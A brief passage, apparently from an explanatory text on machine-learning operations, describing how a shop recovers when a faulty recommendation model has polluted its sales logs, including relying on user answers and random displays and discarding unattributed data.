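If withdrawing the labels leaves too few sales to learn from, as in case 1, the shop has to rely on users' answers and random displays until it has a usable log again. If the team never recorded which model handled each request, it has to discard everything from the weeks when the bad model was running, including sales from other versions.
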